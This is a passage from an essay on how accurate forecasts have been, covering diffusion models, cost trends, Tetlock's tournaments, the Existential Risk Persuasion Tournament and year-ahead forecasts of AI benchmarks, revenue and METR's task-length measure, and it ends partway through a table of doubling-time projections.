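The first term can be the same for a large market with few innovators as for a small one with many, and the second doesn't contain *L*. A forecaster can therefore separate the ceiling from the other unknowns only by using the last term. With the values above, that term changes sales by about 2% when 5% of eventual buyers have adopted. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes on a 2007 review by Chandrasekaran and Tellis, concludes that the Bass model gives stable estimates only after sales have peaked, when a forecaster no longer needs it.

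In *Technological forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) listed 29 growth curves and grouped them by when growth starts to slow. On simulated data, it was easier to identify the right group than the best single curve, and averaging the forecasts of several curves tended to be more accurate than using one. In *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, Meade and Islam (2006) concluded that researchers had established the main models by 1970 and had since mostly made them more flexible, for instance by adding prices, several countries or successive generations of a product. Few questions had been settled, and forecasting with little or no data still needed research.

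Later reviews mostly extend the same models. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, argue that imitation covers much more than word of mouth, since some products become more useful as others adopt them and some signal status. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys versions with prices, product generations and random variation, as well as simulations of individual buyers. These additions make the models more realistic, but each one adds numbers that the forecaster must estimate from the same short data series.

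Slides that Nigel Meade presented to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, show two ways to bring outside information into a forecast. The first lets the ceiling on adoption vary with outside conditions. The second pools data from several countries when each has only a short series, as in the slides' example of digital mobile phones in eight European countries from 1992 to 1999. Pooling works if the countries resemble each other and some are further along, so it can't help with a technology that started everywhere at once.

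### When a steady trend is a fair guide

Past tests support using trends to forecast costs when the data go back at least as many years as the forecast covers. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16 years, the most they could test properly. If trends often changed course, adding older data would have increased the errors.

A forecaster can anticipate some changes in a trend by splitting the total into parts. Since 1980, wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. Suppose a wind farm costs 100, half for turbines and half for everything else. The total first falls by 2% a year, and a forecaster who extends that rate expects 60 after 25 years and 36 after 50, but the total would be 68 and then 56. By this reasoning, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect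 the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect solar to reach about $8 by 2050, because both parts of its building costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, or $12–15 if deployment slows and Wright's law holds.

Other breaks cannot be seen in the earlier data. The cost of building American coal plants fell for most of the twentieth century and began to rise around 1980. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that space launch costs follow Wright's law closely but have fallen by more with each doubling of cumulative output since about 2010. A forecaster who fitted the older curve in 2010 would have predicted launch costs that were too high.

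A break in a trend also leaves the next forecaster with less usable data. The launch study projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year. But 2040 is about as far ahead as 2010 is behind. If yearly data on the new trend go back only to 2010, error in estimating its rate would add as much to the variance of the forecast error as all future shocks combined.

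## Forecasting tournaments: who was accurate, and how far ahead

Trend models need a data series, and many important questions, such as whether two countries will go to war, don't have one. People have to judge these questions, and forecasting tournaments test how well they do it. The organisers write the questions in advance, each with a closing date and resolution criteria. Competitors give probabilities, which they can often change as news comes in, and the organisers score them with a formula announced at the start, usually the Brier score.

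Tournaments avoid the worst problems of the archive audits, because nobody has to decide decades later what a forecaster meant by "soon" or how sure the forecaster was. Competitors also face the same questions, so it is harder to build a good record by picking safe ones. But the organisers choose the questions, and if most are about events that rarely happen, a forecast of "no change" becomes very hard to beat. Most tournaments also need results within a year or two, so they have produced far more evidence about short horizons than long ones.

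### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants gave probabilities for outcomes such as a change of leader or a rise in economic growth, mostly one to five years ahead. Tetlock compared their accuracy with that of specialists from other fields and of simple rules.

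*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the popular reading of Tetlock's 2005 study, that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The 2005 study did find that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, or a rule that repeated past frequencies for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, at a rate that depended on the region and the subject. But the main study had no data on horizons beyond five years, so it could not show that longer forecasts were futile.

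How people thought predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. Tetlock called people who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who drew on many ideas "foxes", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did worst on longer-range forecasts in their own field. Knowing more may have helped them find reasons to believe what they already thought. But Tetlock could not assign people a style of thinking, so foxes may have done better for some other reason, such as caution about extreme probabilities.

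### What the Good Judgment Project tested by experiment

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The project randomly chose who received training and who worked in a team, so it could measure how each affected accuracy. For other traits and habits, it could only check whether they were correlated with accuracy.

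| Trait or practice | Randomised? | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training in probability, under an hour long | Yes | Brier scores 6–11% better than without training |
| Working in a team | Yes | Teams 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year |
| Updating forecasts often | No | Strongest predictor |
| Reasoning ability and political knowledge | No | Moderate predictors |
| Open-minded thinking, measured by questionnaire | No | Weak predictor |

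The training result comes from *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), and the team result comes from the book *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Dan Gardner, 2015). The other three rows come from *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which analyzed forecasts on 199 events.

The training effect is small in absolute terms. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives an average Brier score of 0.21 for first-year volunteers without training, so an improvement of 6–11% lowers it to between 0.19 and 0.20. Detecting a difference that small takes many people and many questions, and the project had both. The training is still worthwhile because it takes only an hour.

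The link between updating and accuracy is harder to interpret, because the tournament averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and decisive news arrives on day 60. Someone who says 50% on the first day and never updates scores 0.25. Someone who starts at 50%, moves to 90% after the news, and is right scores 0.25 for 60 days and 0.01 for 40, or about 0.15 on average. The second person scores better only because of the update, since both made the same forecast on day one. Frequent updating helps people who can revise their forecasts, but it can't help someone who makes a single forecast for a date three years away.

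Each year the project put the most accurate 2% or so of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Superforecasting* reports that most of them stayed near the top the following year, which luck alone would not produce. Having elite teammates probably helped too, but the project did not assign people to these teams at random, so it can't separate that effect from the forecasters' own skill.

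Combining forecasts made both groups more accurate. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts, 25% lower than the 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. The project also gave more weight to the best forecasters and "extremized" the average by pushing it further from 50%, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock.

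Whether extremizing helps depends on whether the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each sees a different piece of evidence that moves them to odds of two to one, or 67%. Someone with both pieces would reach four to one, or 80%, so the average of 67% is too low. If the two had read the same article, 67% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

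Superforecasters have since become the standard for judging AI forecasters. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on a test that keeps adding new questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The newest systems have answered different questions, so the institute compares the two groups using a statistical adjustment that it admits becomes less reliable with time.

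### Ten and 25 years ahead

Tetlock's earlier study also included a few questions with much longer horizons. In 1988, 13 forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and estimated the chance that particular borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues could score the last of these forecasts in 2022. They counted forecasters as specialists if the topic had been a large part of their careers, which gave 4 nuclear specialists in 1988, and 11 nuclear and 9 border specialists in 1997.

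The table shows Brier scores. For every case, the baseline forecasts the share of cases that actually changed. Nobody could have known that share beforehand, so the baseline is unusually hard to beat.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear status:** cases that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
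| **Borders:** cases that changed | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All the forecasters' scores got worse at longer horizons, but so did the baseline's, because more cases had changed by then and the outcomes were more uncertain. Comparing the two is therefore a better measure of skill. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about half the baseline's at 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two thirds of the baseline's at five and ten years, but almost nine tenths at 25, so they had little skill left. Being a border specialist made no difference to accuracy at any horizon.

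Nuclear programmes take years and leave evidence that specialists can interpret. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a companion paper, found that the nuclear specialists did better whatever probability a decision-maker set as the threshold for acting.

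Tetlock and colleagues stress that the evidence is thin. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and all the nuclear changes came from the same three countries. The answer scale had steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer 0% or 10%. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

A single event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. There was no war, and the specialists scored better. If there had been one by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse on the war questions, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

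The study also revealed a common mistake in forecasts for several dates. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 20% chance over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for five years raised their later estimates by less than the formula implies. The formula assumes a constant risk, which a forecaster may have good reason to doubt, but it is a quick check on whether a set of forecasts is consistent.

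### Open Philanthropy's record

Open Philanthropy attaches probabilities to its own forecasts and scores them. Its staff write predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 as true or false.

Prieto reports an average Brier score of 0.217, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score is 0.25 for the uncertainty of the events, about half of which happened, minus 0.037 for the staff's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, plus about 0.004 for calibration error. The staff were well calibrated but not very good at telling which events would happen, which Prieto suggests is because they spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions. They also looked overconfident about events they gave more than a 90% chance, but there were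 only eight of these, of which five happened.

Predictions with longer horizons were about as accurate as those with shorter ones. But nearly half had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more, so this finding provides little evidence about the accuracy of ten-year forecasts. Staff also choose what to predict, and they may make long-range predictions only about things that look predictable.

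Records from other forecasting platforms are consistent with this. Prieto notes that accuracy fell with the horizon in the Good Judgment Project, where other people set the questions. On PredictionBook, a website where users choose their own questions, long-range forecasts did better than short-range ones. Question choice could also explain why Mullins found no decline in accuracy with horizon in the archive audit, since the people who wrote the old reports decided what to forecast.

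Prieto lists other weaknesses. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and might have been generous in doubtful cases. Another 487 predictions had come due but had no score yet, often because staff score them only when they consider renewing a grant. Prieto also looked for patterns after seeing the data, so the finding about horizons is a suggestion to test on other forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

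From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament so far on threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. They answered 172 questions with dates from 2024 to 2100.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) that debates about the distant future tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh the competing claims. The organisers therefore paid for short-range accuracy in the usual way, but for long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what another group of forecasters will answer. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams over four stages, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Even so, Karger,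 Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither superforecasters nor experts changed the other group's views much in four months of discussion.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the participants' scores varied.

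- **Superforecasters and experts.** Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the gap was not statistically significant.
- **The public.** A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile.
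- **Simple rules.** Individual participants did not beat "no change" or a rule that extended the current trend.
- **Medians.** Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat "no change", but they did not beat the trend.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Much of the world is like this, so forecasters should take the result seriously. But average accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of how well people or rules can forecast something that changes very fast, as AI progress did.

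### AI progress beat both groups' forecasts

The institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
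|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the other group. The superforecasters' good record came mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics. Two years before these results, Hadshar (2023) warned in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there was little evidence their accuracy extended to technical subjects or long horizons. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, also notes that superforecasting skill in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to another.

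The failure may have come partly from applying to AI an approach that usually works in politics, which is to start from how often something has happened before and expect little change. Some of the tournament's teams argued along these lines that optimists gave the last few years too much weight compared with the longer run. They would have been right if AI progress had returned to its old pace, but it sped up.

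The superforecasters also seem to have missed some of the latest news. In July 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). In the tournament's first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score would be above 55% in 2024. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round, after one participant cited Minerva's score as a warning not to underestimate progress, but not by enough.

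Superforecasters also could not keep updating their forecasts, and frequent updating was the habit most strongly associated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the surprises came after that. A superforecaster who could have revised the MATH forecast every month until 2024 would surely have come much closer.

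### Why four AI questions cannot rank the groups

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters on all four questions, but these are not four independent wins, because the questions share causes. In 2023 the best MMLU score came from GPT-4, and the best MATH score came from researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics, as Steinhardt describes. One unusually good model could therefore make a forecaster wrong on both questions.

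As a rough calculation, suppose the percentages in the table are the chances each group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. For a well-calibrated forecaster, each percentage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. If four of them are independent, the chance that they add up to *s* or less is *s*⁴/24, as long as *s* is no more than 1. The superforecasters' four add up to 0.389 and the experts' to 0.985. A well-calibrated forecaster would have totals that low about 0.1% and 4% of the time, respectively. Under these assumptions, the superforecasters' view of AI was almost certainly wrong and the experts' was probably wrong too.

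If the four outcomes depend entirely on one thing, such as how fast language models improve, they amount to a single question, and the chances are 9.7% and 24.6%. Neither would be strange for a well-calibrated group. The outcomes are partly dependent, but nobody knows how much. The results are good evidence that both groups underestimated AI progress in 2022, because both missed in the same direction. They are much weaker evidence that AI experts forecast AI better, since whichever group expected faster progress would have scored better on all four.

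The groups of AI experts were also small. Hadshar reports only five to nine on the tournament's two main questions about advanced AI, compared with about 30 superforecasters. One or two unusually optimistic experts can shift the median of a group of five considerably.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture came more slowly

Both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. A forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right for carbon removal, since the International Energy Agency had put the 2022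 total at about 0.01 million tonnes too.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

The kind of question may also have mattered. An AI company can raise a test score by itself, and the score counts as soon as one system achieves it. Carbon capture grows only if someone pays to build and run the plants, so that question was about adoption. The experts may have understood the technology but misjudged who would pay for it. Two questions are too few to show this, but the futurists of the 1960s were also less accurate about economic effects than about what technology could do.

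### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

The organisers hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. They divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

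That leaves a large disagreement about AI unsettled. The superforecasters' median date for the first "advanced AI" was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. Advanced AI meant one system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at job-interview level and learn an old Atari game quickly.

The wording of the question made a large difference here too. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 20.5% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% probability to AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change, which is probably a more demanding definition. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy, and 78 superforecasters answered it, compared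 with about 30 for the question about Bostrom.

The Bostrom question also has a 2030 version, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the AI experts 9%. If Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists, both groups will have been badly wrong, with Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.83. If not, both will score below 0.01.

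## Year-ahead forecasts of AI capability and revenue

People who forecast AI one year ahead can check the result and correct their mistakes before forecasting again. Participants in the 2022 tournament could not do this, and they underestimated AI on all four scored questions. Other groups have made year-ahead forecasts since 2021 and fixed some of their errors, though a few then forecast too high.

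### Mathematics scores in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the website Hypermind to predict the best published scores on four benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems. These were their forecasts for the middle of 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
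| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70% | 67% |

Forecasters expected the score on the MATH benchmark to reach 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast at the time. The score reached 50% in 2022, about three years early, and 70% in 2023. The same forecasters were slightly too optimistic about performance on altered images, so they were not pessimistic about AI in general.

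After the 2022 results, Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for 2023. A year later, Steinhardt judged those forecasts and the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus well calibrated, and ranked the Hypermind forecasters last. Seeing the MATH score jump probably helped, but forecasts made after the jump also started from a higher score.

### 421 forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The research institute Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years sooner than the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023.

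The starting scores in the table are from before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's work scores 1.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
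| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged the forecasts close on every benchmark except Cybench, but the OSWorld forecast now looks like a moderate miss too. The analysis first listed the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and a later correction to 72.6% raised the forecast error from about 6 points to about 13.

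Some of these forecasts were also easier than they look. While the survey was open, o3 raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%, and about two thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after that. Predicting no further change would have given them a 9-point miss on SWE-bench, hardly worse than the median forecast's 7-point miss. On FrontierMath, it would have given them a 17-point miss, while the median forecast missed by less than one point.

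Forecasters seem to have gone wrong on Cybench for two reasons. Many reasoned that the test was hard and did not extend the trend in past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. A forecast of the best *published* score is partly a forecast of what companies will choose to reveal, and here they revealed more than people expected. The miss of 20 percentage points is less striking than it sounds, because it amounts to about eight tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set the record by solving 32 of 39.

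The RE-Bench forecast's near-perfect accuracy depends on which model researchers happened to test. The result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its own models in four areas. The median forecaster gave 60% to a rise in cybersecurity, 65% in model autonomy and 30% in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened, for an average Brier score of

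(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The question on persuasion had no answer, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

Forecasters erred in the other direction on public concern, overestimating the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4%, and the median forecast was 2%, but the result was 0.625%. Some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to raise the figure. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number.

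### Why the revenue forecast was half the result

Revenue forecasts had the largest miss in dollars, and probably the most useful one. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. OpenAI's 2022 projection of its own revenue was also too low.

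The survey page gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, which makes $6.4 billion. Forecasters who multiplied the old figure by a growth rate were therefore bound to come out low. The effect can be separated from the rest of the error:

- The result was 30.4 / 16 = 1.90 times the forecast.
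- The correct baseline was 6.4 / 4.7 = 1.36 times the one on the page.
- Revenue grew by a factor of 30.4 / 6.4 = 4.75, while the forecast was 16 / 4.7 = 3.4 times its baseline. Growth was therefore 1.40 times what forecasters assumed.

The stale baseline (a factor of 1.36) and the growth rate (a factor of 1.40) contributed about equally to the combined error of 1.90. If the median forecaster had applied the same 3.4 growth multiple to the correct baseline, the forecast would have been $21.8 billion, still $8.6 billion too low. Epoch AI's estimate is lower. Many of the written explanations assumed that revenue would double or triple, which gives at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline.

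Some people may have forecast the whole year's revenue instead of December's multiplied by twelve. Of the 33 who explained their answers, two clearly forecast the full-year total, nine clearly used the annualised figure, and 22 were too vague to tell. The confusion could account for part of the miss, but anyone who just multiplied the figure they were shown would have got the same answer under either reading.

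### Forecasters who graded themselves

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher now at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, made forecasts in the same survey a week before o3 appeared. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports being too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised scores days later. Cotra forecast about $17 billion in revenue. This was close to the companies' total revenue for the year, so Cotra at first suspected a misreading of the question, then realised that the forecast came from multiplying the survey's baseline.

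Cotra still came third in the survey's ranking, because almost everyone missed revenue by a similar amount. A forecaster can rank high in a tournament despite a bad forecast if the others made the same mistake.

Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts for 2025 than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project remarks that good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest human-level machines are on track for 2030. The two groups' similar accuracy is a reason not to make that inference.

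The same group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measured how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, taking six months instead of two, which is a pace of about a third.

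The group estimated the overall pace at about 65%, but the figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging across categories gives 58–66%. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which the group considers too many.

The scenario's forecast of 85% on SWE-bench by the middle of 2025 was too high, as the best score by then was 74.5%. Its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low, compared with about $20 billion at the end of the year. The revenue error was much smaller than the survey's, though the scenario's forecast was made four months later and covered only OpenAI.

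Progress on the length of software tasks that AI can complete ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The right figure is 0.66 for scoring what the group published and 1.04 for judging whether the model was any good.

### A measure of task length

METR has tracked this quantity since early 2025, and it has become the most popular single number to forecast. METR calls it a model's "time horizon", which has nothing to do with the horizon of a forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff calculate it:

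1. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve for the agent's chance of success, which falls as the human time rises.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% version is shorter, because the agent has to be more reliable.

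A two-hour result therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, and the agent may need much less time. It is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. METR chose tasks that need no background knowledge and that a computer can score, and its staff found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

In March 2025 the best public model had a 50% task length (the length of task it completes half the time) of about 50 minutes, and this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Some people expected faster growth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments that the length could reach eight hours by August 2025. It reached about 2 hours 17 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* that progress that year was faster than the long-run rate but not by much, with a doubling time of around 135 days. Extending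 the seven-month trend would have given just under an hour and a half, so the actual length fell between the trend and the eight-hour figure.

The old trend did much worse over a longer period. Extending it for 20 months, from March 2025 to November 2026, gives about six hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months takes five doublings, or one every four months. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, this error comes from misjudging the trend. It was small after five months and a factor of four and a half after 20.

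Epoch AI also found a speed-up in several measures of capability around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so forecasters should expect the faster trend to hold mainly for such tasks. Consistent with this, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November tests, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

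### How far to trust the measurements

A forecast can't be scored more precisely than the outcome is measured. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts of the doubling time are therefore easier to score fairly than forecasts of a particular length.

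Equal multiples of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If that is right, a forecaster who measured the trend while models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range should have expected it to slow afterwards. It sped up instead, which makes the recent progress more impressive than the chart suggests.

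METR has also had to keep changing the tasks. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the results of 14 models (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November figure uses new tasks again. A forecast for the end of the year may therefore be scored on a test that did not exist when the forecast was made.

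Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of this kind have been far too high for real work. Naam extrapolated the 80% task length to September 2026 from an index of benchmark scores and got 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is not entirely fair to METR, which never measured the 26.7 hours, but METR's own 80% figure from May, about 3 hours, is already some 15 times OpenAI's. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. The same forecast could be too low on METR's tasks and far too high on work inside the companies.

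### Task-length forecasts for the end of 2026

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the longest 50% task length METR had reported would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and about 40 hours. The best result at the time was just under five hours. Extending the trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra went higher because recent progress had looked faster.

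Seven weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. But the 95% range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was weak evidence for such a large change. METR now reports up to 27 hours, which makes the January forecast look about right and the March one much too high. The new tasks are harder than the ones Cotra had in mind, so the March forecast may be closer than it looks. Still, Cotra erred in opposite directions on benchmarks and revenue in 2025, and in 2026 seems to have overcorrected for a supposed error.

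The LEAP panel, by contrast, forecast too little progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members predicted the longest task length at which an AI model would succeed *80%* of the time by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

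The table shows what different doubling times imply for 31 December.

| Doubling time | Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April | Starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's trend in March 2025) | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | 12.0 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR in November 2026) | 7.5 hours | 13.9 hours |

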